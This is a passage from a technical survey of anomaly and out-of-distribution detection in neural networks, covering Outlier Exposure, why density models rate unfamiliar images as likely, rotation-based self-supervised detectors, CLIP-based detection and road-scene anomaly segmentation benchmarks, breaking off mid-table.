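Two changes to the method might reduce the damage. OECC's confidence term recovers some of the accuracy lost on normal images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.7% before fine-tuning, 71.3% with the outlier term alone and 73.1% with both terms. Wan and colleagues' softened target keeps the classes in the order the network already gives them, so it should be less likely to change the network's answer on an altered image. They measured accuracy only on normal images, where it differed from Outlier Exposure's by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

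A more certain remedy is to freeze the whole network, so that the classifier's answers cannot change on either normal or altered images. Shen and colleagues tried this with a version of RecOE that learns only the two sets of feature directions. It accepted 46.8% of anomalies on ImageNet, which is worse than the full method's 36.3% and only slightly better than Mahalanobis++. Freezing the network therefore loses most of the benefit of training on outliers.

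Li and colleagues' result is a good reason to test accuracy on altered images whenever a classifier is trained on outliers, but the drop may differ in size in other systems. They used one small network, ten classes of tiny images and one outlier collection, and averaged three training runs. They also trained with outliers throughout all 100 epochs, using twice as many outliers as normal images in each batch. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned an already trained CIFAR classifier for ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may disturb its features less. Repeating the experiment with that procedure, and with outliers from a source other than ImageNet, would show how much of the drop comes from Outlier Exposure itself.

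## Why do models of image probability rate unfamiliar images as likely?

A density model learns, without class labels, how probable each possible input is under the training data. Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system could refuse to classify any input whose probability, or likelihood, falls below a threshold. This works only if images unlike the training data get low likelihoods, and *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that modern image models fail a simple test of this. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

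Most of the experiments used Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is a reversible network *f* that turns an image into numbers resembling draws from a simple bell-shaped distribution *p_z*. The likelihood of the image is then

log *p(x)* = log *p_z*(*f(x)*) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

where the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Researchers usually report −log₂ *p(x)* divided by the number of colour values in the image, in bits per dimension, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

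The same thing happened when Glow was trained on clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and then given handwritten digits. It also happened with two other kinds of density model, and averaging five Glow models did not help. The reversal occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

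### Outlier Exposure for density models

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same reversal in PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The AUROC for house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. A density model has no class probabilities to even out, so they fine-tuned it on outliers with a margin loss:

max(0, *N* + nll(*x*) − nll(*x′*))

Here *N* is the number of pixels, nll is the negative log-likelihood, *x* is a normal image and *x′* is an outlier. The loss is zero when the outlier's nll exceeds the normal image's by at least one unit per pixel. For a 32 by 32 image, *N* is 1,024. If the normal image has an nll of 9,000 and the outlier has an nll of 8,500, the loss is 1,524. It falls to zero if the outlier's nll rises to 10,024.

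Two epochs of this training gave the following AUROCs.

| Test anomalies | Likelihood alone | With Outlier Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise with only extreme pixel values | 44.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 76.4% | 90.9% |
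| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Mean | 65.8% | 83.7% |

The improvement on house numbers is large, but a detector set to catch 95% of them would still flag 87% of normal images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) averages 89.3% on the same eight sets without training on outliers. These results give little practical reason to prefer the density model.

Language models are density models too, because multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a passage. Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, and fine-tuned them to spread their predictions evenly over all possible next words (or characters) when the text came from Wikipedia. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an even spread gives every word a score of 13.3 bits, however ordinary the sentence. They tested the models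 on web text such as emails and product reviews. The word-level model's AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%, and its false-alarm rate at 90% detection fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. The character-level model's AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%, but its false-alarm rate was still 89.4%.

### Simple images need fewer bits

One explanation is that likelihood mostly measures how complicated an image is. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of a dataset *q* under a model *p* into two terms:

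E_q [log *p(x)*] = −*H(q)* − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The entropy *H(q)* is the average code length of the data under a perfect model, and the Kullback–Leibler term is the extra length from using the wrong model. A detector needs the Kullback–Leibler term, but the entropy can be much larger.

In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, a Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.06 bits per dimension to encode new house numbers, while one trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.39. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of house numbers therefore added at least 0.33 bits per dimension. But CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 even under the model trained on CIFAR-10, so that model still rated house numbers as more likely.

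Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation based on variance. CIFAR-10 and the house-number images have similar average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less around those averages, so they lie near the middle of the region that CIFAR-10 covers. Similarly, in one dimension, a bell curve fitted to data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 gives a higher average log-likelihood to new data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 than to the training data. For a restricted version of Glow, they derived an approximation that predicts the reversal whatever the model's weights. They could also raise an image's likelihood by making it greyer.

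The design of the networks may add to the problem. Li and colleagues argue that the architecture of flows favours correlations between nearby pixels over the content of the picture. Such correlations hold in almost any photograph and are especially strong in smooth ones.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, correct for complexity directly. They estimate it with a general image compressor and subtract the compressed length *L(x)* from the model's cost:

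*S(x)* = −log₂ *p(x)* − *L(x)*

Glow encodes a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 10,600 bits on average and a house number in about 7,300. If the compressor used 16,000 and 10,000 bits, subtracting those sizes from Glow's would give scores of −5,400 and −2,700. The house number would correctly get the higher anomaly score, because Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, would save fewer bits on it than on the photograph.

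### High density is not the same as typical

Another explanation is that house numbers may really have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Yet nobody would expect to see all heads, because there are vastly more sequences with about 75 heads. Those sequences make up the typical set, which holds nearly all the probability.

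In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. In the Glow experiment, the training images averaged 3.39 bits per dimension. New CIFAR-10 images were 0.08 bits away on average, while house numbers were one bit away. The test detected anomalies in several cases where plain likelihood had failed. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the density model is bad.

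Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think it is. The typicality argument requires that CIFAR-10's source could in principle produce a house number, which they find implausible even with infinitely many samples. They also consider the choice of typical set arbitrary. Replacing one of the sequences with 75 heads with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, but includes the supposed anomaly. Li and colleagues similarly object that, in many dimensions, the centre of a bell-shaped distribution looks atypical when judged by distance from the centre but perfectly typical when judged by the average coordinate.

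Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that the true probability of a house number is zero and the models' estimates are wrong, though perhaps only slightly. For example, if a source produces a million images with equal probability, a model that spreads slightly more than 1% of the total probability over 10,000 images the source never produces can make each of them more likely than any real image. The model would still generate real images almost 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood would fall only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 anomalous images instead of 10,000, moving about 0.01% would be enough. A model can therefore generate images well and still be poor at detecting anomalies. Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of anomalous images and found that the likelihood of normal images could stay high, so this type of network can represent a better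 solution than ordinary training finds.

I find no experiment that decides between these accounts.

 

### Comparing two models

Likelihood ratios work around the problem by using a second density model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each input has a background part and a part specific to the training data. In Fashion-MNIST, the background is the black area around the garment, and the likelihood correlated with the share of black pixels at 0.85. Images of digits have more black pixels, so they receive a high likelihood.

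Ren and colleagues train one model *p* on the normal data and a background model *p*₀ on copies in which they have randomly changed some of the values, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the garments but leaves much of the background. The familiarity score is

log *p(x)* − log *p*₀*(x)*

If both models handle the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. The AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for digits against clothing, and from 9.5% to 93% for house numbers against CIFAR-10. However, Ren and colleagues used other anomalies, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 images, to choose the amount of noise.

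Their test on bacterial DNA is more realistic. The normal data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the anomalies came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which is a poor indicator of whether its class is new. The ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, compared with 63.4% for the MSP and 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. This was the best result of the methods compared, but well below the near-perfect score on clothing.

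### Why no correction works everywhere

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that every detection score misses some kind of anomaly entirely, even if it uses the true distribution of normal data. A score is a single number, and many different inputs share the same one. For example, if normal data has a round bell-shaped distribution on a plane, its density depends only on distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a diagonal line, at the same distance from the centre, produces data that looks nothing like the original. But its densities under the original distribution are distributed in the same way, so a test based on density does no better than chance. The typicality test fails here too, because it uses the same densities.

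The theorem does not show that the missed anomalies matter in practice, but some do, according to tests in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), which proposes a rival method. These are AUROCs for a density model trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
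| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 63.0% | 96.7% | 62.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 100.0% | 99.1% | 50.8% |
| Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% |

Both corrections fix the well-known failure on digits, but each reduces a nearly perfect result elsewhere to little better than guessing. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) also reports that methods relying on artificially altered inputs fail on some datasets.

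### When a worse model detects better

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model measures something different from what anomaly detection requires. In their example, normal data come from a bell curve centred at 0 and anomalies from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a bell curve of the same width centred at μ and flags points far from μ.

The correct model has μ = 0 and an AUROC of 85.5%. It makes avoidable mistakes with normal points on the left, such as rating one at −1.5 as more anomalous than an anomaly at 1. Moving the centre to −1 makes the model fit the normal data worse but raises the AUROC to 91.9%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model comes to rank points as more anomalous the further right they are, and the AUROC approaches 92.1%. This is the maximum because the best possible score, the density ratio *p*(*x* | anomaly)/*p*(*x*),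 equals exp(2*x* − 2) here and also rises from left to right.

The worse model does better only because the anomalies are on the right. If they were centred at −2, the model at μ = −1 would have an AUROC of exactly 50%, while the correct model would still have 85.5%. The example therefore gives good reason to consider which anomalies to expect, but little reason to use a bad density model when nobody knows. The result also depends on the two curves overlapping. If normal data could never produce the anomalies, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath believe is the case for house numbers and CIFAR-10, a perfect density model would assign them zero density and detect them all.

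Real models show a similar conflict. Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihood on faces detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, detection got worse as likelihood improved. They also fitted bell curves to a classifier's ImageNet features, as the Mahalanobis method does. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one, detection of new classes steadily improved even though the fit steadily worsened.

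They then tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its training loss gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. As an anomaly score, this loss worked fairly well on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

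This result is for the raw loss, and a corrected score may do better. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood that comes from low noise levels. Its Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio performed about as well as the best detectors based on other generative models. Earlier diffusion detectors instead measured how well the model reconstructs an image, which would fail if the model reconstructed unfamiliar textures accurately.

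## Can guessing an image's rotation reveal anomalies?

Rotation prediction trains a network to estimate how far a photograph has been turned. This can help detect anomalies because the network tends to be less accurate on kinds of image it wasn't trained on. Like a density model, it needs no class labels. But a density model's likelihood depends heavily on simple properties such as smoothness, which don't change when an image is turned, whereas predicting rotation usually requires some information about shape. For example, a network may be able to recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but it needs more than the stripes to tell whether the zebra is upside down.

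### A puzzle that supplies its own answers

In self-supervised learning, researchers turn unlabelled data into a puzzle whose answer they already know, such as restoring the colours of a picture they have made grey. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, used one of the simplest puzzles. They turned each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to pick the right angle from those four. The loss for an image *x* is

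−(1/4) Σ_r log *p*(*r* | *R_r(x)*)

where *R_r(x)* is the image turned by *r* degrees and *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct angle.

People usually photograph things upright, so a network that can find a dog's head and legs can predict how the picture has been rotated. Gidaris and colleagues found that their network focused on parts such as eyes, noses and tails. Right-angle turns only rearrange the pixels, so unlike resizing, they leave few traces that the network could use to detect the rotation without recognizing the object.

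To test what the network had learned, they trained the first two of its three blocks on rotations alone, froze them, and trained the last block to classify CIFAR-10 objects. The network reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% when all three blocks were trained on labels. With random weights in the first two blocks, it reached 72.5%.

### The first detector

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) applied the idea to one-class detection, where every training image belongs to a single normal class. They combined the four rotations with mirroring and nine shifts to make 72 versions of each image, and trained a network to identify which transformation had produced each version. A simple score for a new image is the probability the network gives to the transformation actually applied, averaged over all 72 versions.

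Their main score also allows for the network's usual mistakes. For each transformation *T_i*, it fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, to the network's outputs *y* on normal images. The familiarity score is then

Σ_i (*α_i* − 1) · log *y*(*T_i(x)*)

where the vector *α_i* holds the fitted parameters. It did slightly better than the simple average.

The usual test treats each CIFAR-10 class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Golan and El-Yaniv's method had a mean AUROC of 86.0%, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD, the best of the earlier methods they compared. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, their method scored 88.8%, while none of the earlier methods did much better than chance. The advantage almost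 disappeared on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, where their method scored 93.5% and a classic method working on raw pixels scored 92.8%.

They also checked what a high score means by altering an image of a handwritten 0 to raise its score under a network trained on 3s. The 0 ended up looking like a 3, while real 3s hardly changed when altered the same way.

### Adding up four guesses

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues improved on this detector in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Their simplest version uses only rotation. It turns the test image to four angles and adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the true angle each time.

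| True angle | Probability given to it: car | Probability given to it: bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 180° | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 270° | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 3.70 | 1.50 |

The highest possible sum is 4. A network that gives every angle a probability of 0.25 gets a sum of 1, and so does one that always predicts "upright". The anomaly score is the negative of the sum, so the bird, at −1.5, ranks as more anomalous than the car, at −3.7.

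The full method also shifts each turned image by 0 or 8 pixels in either direction, vertically and horizontally, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions. Golan and El-Yaniv's network had a single output with one class per version. This one has three output layers, or heads, which separately guess the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift. The score adds the three correct probabilities over all 36 versions, so a perfect network would reach 108. (The paper prints this sum as the anomaly score without the minus sign, although a high sum means a familiar image.)

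| Detector | Mean AUROC, one CIFAR-10 class as normal |
| --- | --- |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% |
| Golan and El-Yaniv's method, as listed in the 2019 paper | 82.3% |
| Rotation only | 83.3% |
| Classifier trained with Outlier Exposure | 87.3% |
| Rotation and shifts | 90.1% |
| Rotation and shifts, with Outlier Exposure | 95.6% |

The improvement over Golan and El-Yaniv is 7.8 points in this table, but only 4.1 points over the 86.0% they reported. The Outlier Exposure classifier in the table learned to separate the normal class from 80 Million Tiny Images. It did better than rotation and shifts on airplanes (87.6% against 77.5%) and frogs, but worse on the other eight classes. In the combined method, the network learned to spread its guesses evenly on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues rotated and shifted the outliers too, so that the network could not recognise them by their lack of these changes.

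For a harder test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of 30 ImageNet classes. Rotation alone scored 65.3%, and adding shifts raised this to 77.9%. Adding self-attention, which helps the network compare distant parts of an image, raised the score to 84.8%. It reached 85.7% when the network also had to guess whether the image had been resized. The classifier trained on outliers scored only 56.1%. The researchers concluded that self-supervision could surpass a fully supervised detector, which trains on labelled outliers.

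### Objects that look the same when turned

A ball looks much the same at every angle, so a network trained on balls cannot learn to guess their rotation. Gidaris and colleagues noted this exception for round objects, and Golan and El-Yaniv measured how a similar symmetry affects detection. They trained a network on the digit 8 to tell ordinary images from mirrored ones, which is nearly impossible because an 8 is almost symmetrical. The AUROC for detecting 3s as anomalies was 64.6%. When 3 was the normal digit and 8 the anomaly, the AUROC was 95.7%, because the network had learned to recognise a mirrored 3 but could not do the same for an 8.

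So symmetry hurts detection mainly when the normal class has it. Choosing another transformation can help. When the network trained on 8s had to detect a shift of seven pixels instead of mirroring, the AUROC for 3s rose to 91.9%. But someone has to choose transformations that suit the normal class.

Some of Golan and El-Yaniv's worst results on CIFAR-100 may have a similar cause. The AUROC was 65.0% with insects as the normal class and 58.0% with other invertebrates, where the classic method reached 65.0% on raw pixels. They attributed these results to the variety within the classes, but many of these animals also have no obvious upright position when photographed from above.

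The opposite problem arises when an anomaly has the same orientation cues as the normal class. A network trained on horses can probably predict a deer's rotation too, since both animals have legs underneath and often stand on grass. It will then assign high probabilities to the deer's correct rotations as well. Golan and El-Yaniv likewise expect detection to improve as the transformations become harder to guess on anomalies.

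### Rotation as a second task for a classifier

A classifier with many classes can learn to predict an image's rotation alongside its main task. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a second head for predicting the angle and trained both heads together. The detector combined the classifier's confidence with the error in the predicted rotation. Across eight kinds of anomaly, the mean AUROC was 96.2%, compared with 91.4% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an ordinarily trained classifier.

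The formula printed for this detector cannot be right as an anomaly score. It is

KL(*U* ‖ *p*(*y*|*x*)) − (1/4) Σ_r log *p*(*r* | *R_r(x)*)

where *U* gives every class the same probability. The first term is zero when the class probabilities are even and grows as the classifier becomes more confident, so it is usually higher for familiar images. The rotation term grows as the guesses get worse, so it is usually higher for unfamiliar ones.

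Suppose the classifier gives the familiar car a probability of 0.91 for "automobile" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The first term is 1.85, and the rotation guesses in the table above add 0.08, for a total of 1.93. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a top probability of 0.19, 0.09 for every other class, and the same rotation guesses as the bird. Its terms are 0.03 and 1.06, for a total of 1.09, so the familiar car gets the higher anomaly score. Subtracting the first term instead gives −1.77 for the car and 1.03 for the unfamiliar image, which is the right order. Given the strong results, the error is probably in the printed formula and not in the experiments.

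The gain depended on the type of anomaly. With the threshold set to catch 95% of each set of anomalies, the false alarm rate fell from 25.7% to 2.7% for house numbers, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% for CIFAR-100, although the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose from 87.2% to 90.9%. According to the paper's abstract, self-supervision greatly helps with difficult outliers close to the normal data, but CIFAR-100 was the only such test in this experiment, and its false alarm rate barely fell. The comparison also changes both the training and the score, so it does not show how much each contributed.

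Golan and El-Yaniv had tried a similar two-headed network and used only the transformation head for detection. They reported an AUROC of 95.7% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on shrunken ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.1% for ODIN. A network can evidently detect many unfamiliar images without using its class probabilities.

Rotation training seems to help a classifier with altered images of known classes, whereas Outlier Exposure can make it worse on them. In the 2019 experiments, rotation training raised accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 72.3% to 76.9% and slightly raised accuracy on clean images.

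### A stronger test of training on outliers

Later experiments contradicted the claim that self-supervision beats training on outliers. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained plain two-class classifiers to separate the normal class from the same outlier collections. These classifiers reached a mean AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on the 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 90.1% and 85.7% for the 2019 self-supervised method.

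Ruff and colleagues also reran the 2019 paper's outlier-trained baseline, which uses a loss that emphasises hard examples. It scored 97.5% on ImageNet, rather than the 56.1% originally reported. They could not determine why the original score was so low because the code for that experiment was not public. One explanation they offer is that the original batches did not contain equal numbers of normal images and outliers. Most of self-supervision's large lead on ImageNet was therefore due to the baseline's low score.

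The classifiers needed surprisingly few outliers. A classifier trained with 64 random images as outliers did better on the ImageNet test than the 2019 method. Even one class of outliers could be enough to train a useful detector. A network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting other objects that weren't automobiles, in a test with no beavers.

This is surprising because a plain classifier only has to draw a boundary between normal images and its training outliers, and new anomalies could easily fall on the normal side. Ruff and colleagues compared the plain classifier with a hypersphere classifier, which pulls normal images towards a centre. Its basic loss is ‖*φ(x)*‖² for a normal image and −log(1 − exp(−‖*φ(x′)*‖²)) for an outlier, where *φ* gives the image's position relative to the centre. The loss for an outlier falls from 2.35 at a squared distance of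 0.1 to 0.05 at a squared distance of 3. The hypersphere classifier scored 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on ImageNet, so the tighter boundary made little difference when outliers were plentiful.

Ruff and colleagues think a few photographs help detection a lot because each contains unfamiliar features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. When they blurred the 64 outliers slightly, removing fine detail, detection quickly got worse.

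However, the CIFAR-10 test has the same weakness as in the original Outlier Exposure experiments. The outliers came from the collection that supplied the CIFAR images, and that collection probably still contained other photographs of dogs and trucks. The ImageNet outliers also shared a source with the test anomalies, but that result is more convincing because Ruff and colleagues removed whole classes.

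### Where random outliers stop helping

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, extended these experiments and found clearer limits. They searched for the most useful training outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes. With that one image, the hypersphere classifier reached a mean AUROC of 79.3% and the plain classifier 75.5%. With the worst outlier, the plain classifier fell to 26.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Because they chose these images using test results, the figures show how much one outlier can matter, not what an operator could expect from one.

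Random photographs helped much less when the anomalies were subtle or unlike ordinary scenes. When one kind of texture was the normal class and other textures were the anomalies, classifiers trained with outliers scored about 73%. On MVTec-AD, a collection of images of manufactured objects, including defective ones such as damaged screws, the plain classifier scored 66% and the hypersphere classifier about 70%. Adding more random outliers hardly helped, since unrelated photographs contain little information about what such defects look like.

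On Fashion-MNIST, the best method trained with outliers scored 87.7%, while Golan and El-Yaniv had reported 93.5% without them. The set-ups differ in details, but the gap suggests that self-supervision is still useful where good outliers are hard to find.

### Contrastive learning

CSI, which Tack and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines the 2019 method with contrastive learning, which trains a network to place slightly altered copies of the same image close together in its feature space and different images further apart. CSI also pushes strongly altered copies, such as rotated ones, away from the original, and still trains the network to identify the transformation. Its anomaly score combines the transformation predictions with the new image's similarity to the nearest training image in feature space. A deer whose rotation is easy to guess can therefore still get a high anomaly score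 if its features differ from those of every training horse.

In a comparison by Liznerski and colleagues, CSI without outliers reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on the 30 ImageNet classes. They list the 2019 method, also without outliers, at 90.1% and 84.8%. The second figure matches its score before the resizing task was added. A plain classifier needed about 256 random outliers to beat it on ImageNet.

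SSD, a detector from 2021, also learns features by contrastive training on unlabelled normal images. It then scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the training features, so it doesn't have to guess any transformation.

### Features learned elsewhere

Large pretrained networks changed one-class detection more than any refinement of rotation did. Instead of learning about shapes from a few thousand pictures of one class, a detector could reuse features from a network trained on far more images. DN2 compares a new image with its nearest normal neighbours in the features of an ImageNet-trained network, and scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10. PANDA adapts these features to the normal class by pulling normal images together, while preventing the network from mapping every image to the same point. It reached 96.2% without training on outliers.

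Liznerski and colleagues went further and used no training images from the test at all. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar features. For the normal class "ship", they compared each image with the phrases "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the image's cosine similarities to the first and second phrases, the anomaly score is

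exp(100*s*₂) / (exp(100*s*₁) + exp(100*s*₂))

Similarities of 0.27 and 0.22 give a score of 0.007, and similarities of 0.20 and 0.22 give 0.88.

| Normal class taken from | Best outlier-trained method without pretraining | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| 200 bird species | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
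| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| MNIST digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

By 2022, therefore, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests could hardly separate the best methods. But a detector that starts from CLIP solves a different problem from one trained only on pictures of ships. The CLIP detector needs the name of the normal class, and its features were learned from a collection that probably contains many of the supposed anomalies. Rotation remained a subject of research, and at a 2024 conference Wang, Wang and colleagues still described the detection performance of rotation-based methods as impressive.

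Liznerski and colleagues warn that such overlap could make results on these tests misleading. They also cite an experiment in which CLIP's developers removed overlapping images from their test sets and found that average performance changed little. Memorised test pictures are therefore an unlikely explanation, but CLIP could still have learned what trucks and dogs look like from other pictures. Its poor result on MNIST shows that its general features do not suit every kind of image. On the manufacturing defects, where random outliers barely helped, one method built on pretrained features reached about 99%.

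## How can a driving system mark unknown objects pixel by pixel?

A driving system has to locate unknown objects, and a single score for the whole image does not give a location. A mattress on the road may fill less than 1% of a frame in which everything else is familiar, so a whole-image detector could easily rate the frame as normal. Even a correct alarm would not show whether the object is in the car's lane or in a front garden.

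Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "road", "car" or "pedestrian". The network computes a separate set of logits for each pixel, so a 1,280 by 720 image requires about 920,000 classifications. Like any ordinary classifier, it must assign a known class each time, even when the object is unknown. Anomaly segmentation adds an anomaly score for each pixel. The simplest detectors apply whole-image scores, such as MaxLogit, to each pixel.

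Segmentation networks also rely on the surroundings of each pixel, which can mislead them. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) shows a street scene in which a network confidently labels an oversized telephone on the road as a car. Large things on a road are usually vehicles, so the context supports the wrong label.

### Where test sets get their unknown objects

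No test set can include every unusual object that might appear on a road, so each one is a compromise. Lost and Found contains real street scenes with small hazards on the road. Its makers matched the images to Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes with 19 classes, so the style of the photographs gives a detector trained on Cityscapes few clues. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the images come from one city and show only 35 different objects. Methods may train on many of these, which leaves nine that are new at test time. The hazards fill only 0.11% of an image on average.

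*Fishyscapes* (2019) gets more variety by pasting objects from other photographs into Cityscapes scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues object that pasting leaves signs that an object was added. In one example, they estimated the direction of the light by hand and found that it differed between the object and the street. Pasted objects may also face an unnatural way. Software for detecting doctored photographs can pick up such inconsistencies, and an anomaly detector might learn to do the same, though the example doesn't show that any detector did.

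The second part of Fishyscapes partly addresses this criticism by using real images from Lost and Found. Fishyscapes' lead author, Hermann Blum, also co-wrote *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a later benchmark. Its abstract lists synthetic data among the faults of earlier test sets, so Blum seems to accept at least part of the criticism.

Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards to include varied unknown objects without pasting them into images. They placed 250 three-dimensional models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and rendered each scene with the objects in it so that light and shadow fell on them correctly. Three simulated towns supply 5,125 training images with 12 classes, a fourth supplies 1,031 validation images without anomalies, and two more supply 1,500 test images. The objects include camels, bathtubs, pirate ships and grand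 pieces of furniture, and the researchers warn that their sizes and positions may be unrealistic. The lighting is consistent, but objects such as whales make the dataset an odd test of what a car will encounter. Results on computer graphics may also differ from results with a real camera.

BDD-Anomaly, the companion set, uses real footage. Hendrycks and colleagues took BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes, and moved every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train out of the training and validation data. That left 6,280 images for training and 910 for validation, with 810 of the removed images used for testing. The objects appear in natural places and fill 0.83% of an image on average. But there are only three kinds, and trains are rare, with 180 examples against 4,296 motorcycles and 10,229 bicycles. A real driving system would also learn to recognize all three. Together,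 StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly form the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, and each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

SegmentMeIfYouCan again uses real objects and has two tasks. In the anomaly task, a detector must find any object of an unfamiliar category, anywhere in the picture. The test set has 100 photographs from the web, with another ten for validation. This set was developed from RoadAnomaly, an earlier set of 60 web images from the Swiss university EPFL. In the obstacle task, a detector must find anything lying on the road, whether or not its category is familiar. That test set has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with another 30 for validation.

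The organisers keep the test labels private, so developers cannot tune their methods on them. The main weaknesses are the small number of images and, in the anomaly task, the variety of cameras and landscapes. A network trained on German streets may respond to unfamiliar scenery as well as to unfamiliar objects.

Detecting new categories differs from detecting obstacles because an object can be dangerous without being unfamiliar. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree that has fallen across the road. Vegetation is a category in the network's training data, and only the tree's position is abnormal. A perfect detector of new categories would therefore not flag the tree, although a perfect obstacle detector would.

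### Many false alarms in the 2019 results

MaxLogit did best on both parts of CAOS, but most of the pixels it flagged were still false alarms. The table gives the 2019 results, with false alarms measured at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Score | StreetHazards: FPR95 | StreetHazards: AUPR | BDD-Anomaly: FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly: AUPR |
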